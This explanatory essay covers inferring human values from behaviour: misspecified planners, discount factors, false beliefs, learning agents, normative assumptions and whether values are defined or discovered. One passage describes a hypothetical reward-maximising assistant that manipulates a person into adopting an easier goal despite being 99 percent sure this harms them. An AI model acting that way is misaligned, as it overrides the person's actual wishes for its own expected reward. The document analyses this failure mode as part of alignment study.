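Nobody knows people's planners exactly, but a good approximation may be enough. Skalse and Abate study a learner that assumes one behavioural model while observing someone who follows another. They call the assumed model robust to this error if, with unlimited data, the learner still finds a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. A stricter version requires the two reward functions to rank all policies the same way.

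The Boltzmann-rational model passes the weaker test if the person takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. Suppose a commuter likes cycling best, then the bus, then driving. The commuter cycles on 50 percent of days, drives on 40 percent because the car is convenient, and takes the bus on 10 percent. The learner will correctly infer that cycling is best but wrongly rank the car above the bus.

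To pass the stricter test, the learner can be wrong only about β, the person's reliability. If β is 2 and the learner assumes it is 1, the learner infers differences in value that are twice as large as the true ones, but the ranking stays the same. The maximum-causal-entropy model passes the stricter test only for mistakes about λ, the weight on entropy. The model of perfectly optimal behaviour isn't robust to any error.

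Even mistaking one noisy model for the other can be harmful. In the earlier job example, the same behaviour implied that staying earned more reward under the Boltzmann model but less under maximum causal entropy.

None of the three models is robust to mistakes about the discount factor in environments where actions affect what happens next, or to mistakes about the transition probabilities. Suppose a person in the job example has a discount factor of 0.89 and resigns, but the learner assumes 0.9. The learner might infer rewards of 0 for staying, −850 for resigning and 100 for each step in retirement, which would make resigning worth −850 + 9 × 100 = 50. Under the person's real discount factor, resigning would be worth −850 + 8.09 × 100 = −41. If the learner later corrected the discount factor but kept these rewards, it would recommend staying.

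A false belief has a similar effect, because the person plans with the wrong transition probabilities. Suppose a commuter gives a reward of 4 to a punctual bus, −6 to a late one and 0 to walking. The bus is late one day in five, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 6 = 2. But the commuter walks, because they think the bus is late half the time, which would make waiting worth −1. If a learner assumes that the commuter knows the true probability and that a punctual bus is worth 4, it must conclude that a late bus has a reward of −16 or less. An assistant with this reward function would recommend walking, even though it could correct the mistake by showing the commuter the bus records.

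Skalse and Abate also measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. They show that no bound below 0.5 can hold for every reward function, however small the mistake about the discount factor or the transition probabilities. Two reward functions at that distance have almost nothing in common. As with transfer to new environments, these are worst cases, and the −850 in the example is hardly typical.

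Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for small errors in the policy itself, such as those from limited data. Suppose a person values one option 0.001 more than another, and β is 1. They choose it with probability 0.50025, while someone with the opposite preference chooses it with probability 0.49975. A tiny error in these probabilities would reverse the inferred preference. But the proof applies only to people who are almost indifferent, and Skalse and Abate suggest excluding such reward functions by setting a minimum size. A minimum size would not solve the problems with discount factors and beliefs.

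### People who are still learning

Some mistakes disappear with experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers an observer who watches someone find out what they like, such as a viewer exploring different kinds of film. The paper first assumes only that the viewer is a *no-regret learner*, meaning that their average shortfall per choice, compared with always making the best choice, tends to zero.

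The observer can then do nearly as well as the viewer by predicting that the kind of film the viewer chose last is the best. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the viewer's total shortfall after T choices is at most √T, the observer's total shortfall is at most 1 + √T. After 10,000 choices, that bound is about 0.01 per choice.

However, the viewer's choices may not identify the reward function. Suppose there are only thrillers and comedies, and the viewer always chooses thrillers. This viewer has no regret whether thrillers have a reward of 1 and comedies 0, or both have a reward of 0.5. These two reward functions are 0.71 apart, so any estimate must be wrong by at least 0.35 in one of the two cases, however long the observer watches. In general, like the commuter who always cycles, a no-regret learner reveals no more than a preferred action in each state.

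Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that the observer can learn more if the viewer's reward estimates become accurate over time and the viewer chooses among films by the Boltzmann rule with a known β. The observer can then infer differences in reward from the logarithms of the viewer's choice frequencies, as with the noisy behaviour discussed earlier. Early mistakes distort these frequencies, but this effect fades as the record grows. If the viewer learns fast enough and keeps choosing every kind of film often enough, the observer's average error falls roughly as 1/√T.

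The observer can tell the viewer's preferences from mistakes by assuming that the mistakes fade and that the viewer then chooses in a known way. If a person never stops making a mistake, such as staying up too late, an observer using the same method will take it for a preference.

### Assumptions that people share

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of inferring values. People judge what others want all the time, and they often agree, for instance that someone is angry or too drunk to decide sensibly. Since observation alone cannot justify these judgements, people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and how they reason. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*.

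Even a weak assumption about how people choose can have a large effect on what we infer about their values. Suppose either watching or sleeping has a reward of 1, the other has a reward of 0, and both possibilities are equally likely at first. If we assume that people choose the better action with probability 0.8, then after seeing the person watch, we should think watching is four times as likely as sleeping to be the better action. If we assume a probability of 0.2, the same observation makes sleeping four times as likely as watching to be better.

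As with the designer who copied one reward function to several maps, repeated observations add information only if they don't all contain the same mistake. Ten nights of watching raise the odds from 4 to 1 to about a million to one if the person's mistakes are independent from night to night, but the odds stay at 4 to 1 if a person who makes this mistake makes it every night.

Most of us would also take it as good evidence of a mistake if the person said the next morning, "I wish I had gone to bed." This inference assumes that such regrets are usually sincere and reflect what the person values. We have to make that assumption because, formally, the statement is just another action, and every reward function is compatible with it under some planner.

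In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, a blog post that returns to the poker game, Armstrong describes the problem as "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". We could find out whether Alice wants money or Bob from what she tells her friends, or from what she does after glimpsing his cards. In theory, an agent could want Bob and still act exactly like someone who wants money in all these situations, but we would not recognise it as human. Armstrong therefore suggests extracting the assumptions people already use to interpret each other, which would be enough to infer anyone's values, instead of deriving the right assumptions from philosophical principles.

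One commenter objected that these assumptions are just as hard to identify as the values themselves, because we would also have to infer from behaviour how a person judges others, and the same theorem applies. Armstrong agreed that identifying the assumptions was no easier, but thought it could be done by examining the person's internal reasoning.

The poker game gives a simple example of this. One program estimates Alice's chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. Another estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Both call in this situation, but the first seems to be aimed at winning money and the second at letting Bob win. The programs' internal workings are not part of the policy, so the theorem doesn't rule out using them to infer values. However, we have to know that the variable called "probability of winning" represents that probability,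 and variables in a brain aren't labelled.

Knowing an agent's complete program may not be enough to tell what it wants either. Armstrong's earlier post describes an agent that presses one button until somebody presses a switch, then presses a second button until somebody presses the switch again, and so on. Although we know everything about how this agent works, three interpretations fit. The agent may want to press the first button and be coerced whenever it presses the second. It may want to press the second and be free to do so only after the switch is pressed. Or the switch may change what it wants.

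The choice between them matters if an assistant can influence people. Armstrong and Mindermann consider an assistant that can manipulate a person into pursuing a different goal. Suppose the person earns an average of 0.1 per step when left alone, and would earn 0.095 after the manipulation. The assistant gives a 1 percent probability to the theory that manipulation changes what the person wants, in which case the new goal would be so easy that the person would earn 1 per step. Manipulating the person then has an expected reward of

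0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.095 = 0.104,

which is more than 0.1. An assistant that maximises expected reward would therefore manipulate the person, even though it is 99 percent sure that this would be harmful.

Commenters also object that people's own judgements can be mistaken. My current opinion of what you want may rest on bad information or confused philosophy, and I might change it after thinking for longer. An assistant that adopted my opinion would copy any such errors. Armstrong proposes including people's views about how their values should develop, but he doesn't claim to have a complete method for combining them.

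### Learning people's mistakes

We could try to learn the planner instead of assuming one. Some researchers have modeled specific biases and inferred their strength together with the person's preferences. For example, the hyperbolic discounting mentioned earlier could weight a reward t periods away by 1/(1 + t). Suppose that watching a video gives an immediate reward of 6 and going to bed gives a reward of 10 one period later. At bedtime, the video is worth 6 and sleep is worth 10/2 = 5, so the person watches. Five periods earlier, the video was worth 6/6 = 1 and sleep was worth 10/7 ≈ 1.43, so the person planned to go to bed.

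Exponential discounting can't explain this change of mind if the rewards stay the same, so the data can reveal the bias when we consider only these two models. But the data don't show which of the two decisions was the mistake. Most people would side with the earlier plan, perhaps because they have broken similar plans themselves, but the person may instead have underestimated in advance how enjoyable the video would be.

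In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried a more flexible approach, learning the planner with a neural network. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a promising first attempt and say it relies on assuming either that people are close to the noisily rational model or that the learner can first study the planner in examples where the reward is known. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues learned the behavioural model and the reward function in separate steps and found significant practical difficulties.

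Examples with known rewards would rule out the degenerate explanations for those tasks. If we know that a tennis player wants to win, we can see when the player serves badly. To apply what we learn to other tasks, we must assume that people make the same kinds of mistakes when we don't know what they want. This assumption may fail, since someone who is good at tennis may be bad at planning for retirement. We also need somebody to tell us the rewards in the known examples, and we have to believe them.

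### Discovering values or defining them

The blog post *Learning values, or defining them?* questions whether there is a true reward function to discover. It compares the question of whether there is a teapot somewhere between the orbits of Earth and Mars with the question of who won the 1986 World Cup match between England and Argentina, in which Diego Maradona scored with his hand. We think the teapot question has an answer, even though we may never learn it. We know everything relevant about the match, but the answer still depends on whether "won" means the official result or a victory within the rules.

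On this view, questions about values are more like the football match. A procedure for inferring values proposes a definition of what the person values rather than estimating a hidden reward function, so we should ask whether the definition is good. Armstrong makes a related argument in *Figuring out what Alice wants*, suggesting that the assumptions people use to interpret each other are part of what "human values" means.

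This would turn the choice of planner into a convention, like an economist's choice of an anchor action. The inferred values would then be unique, but the choice could still do harm. If we defined people's values by the greedy planner, nobody could make a mistake, and there would be no point in helping anyone choose better. To reject that definition, we need some standard beyond the procedure itself. One commenter on Armstrong's post suggests using what we would conclude about a person's values after much more time and information, but admits that this definition is rough and that we can't apply it while we are still reflecting.

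Researchers often leave this question open. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They found that 79 percent neither defined nor described values, 82 percent used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 90 percent treated them as measurable. They argue that real values can be plural, depend on culture and change over time, and that a single fixed utility function leaves out these features.

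These percentages partly reflect how Smart and colleagues chose the papers. All 94 cite at least one of four influential works, most of which are about learning from human preferences, so preferences were likely to dominate. The reviewers also agreed only about 75 percent of the time on whether a paper defined values. But the objection doesn't depend on the exact figures. If a person has no fixed ranking of outcomes, the problem is that no ranking is the true one, rather than that several fit the data equally well.

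*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, another blog post, is more optimistic about inconsistent values. It suggests that evolution compressed human motivation into a small number of dimensions, with inconsistency as a side effect. Using a formula by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng, it calculates that learning values with 1,000 dimensions could take at least 20 billion demonstrations, and that having only ten dimensions would reduce this by a factor of about 200. The author is not confident in these numbers, and the formula gives a sufficient amount of data, not a minimum.

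If values had fewer dimensions, they would be easier to learn once we knew the planner, but that would not be enough to identify the planner. Even if a person cared about only one thing, the opposite value combined with a reversed planner would predict the same behavior.
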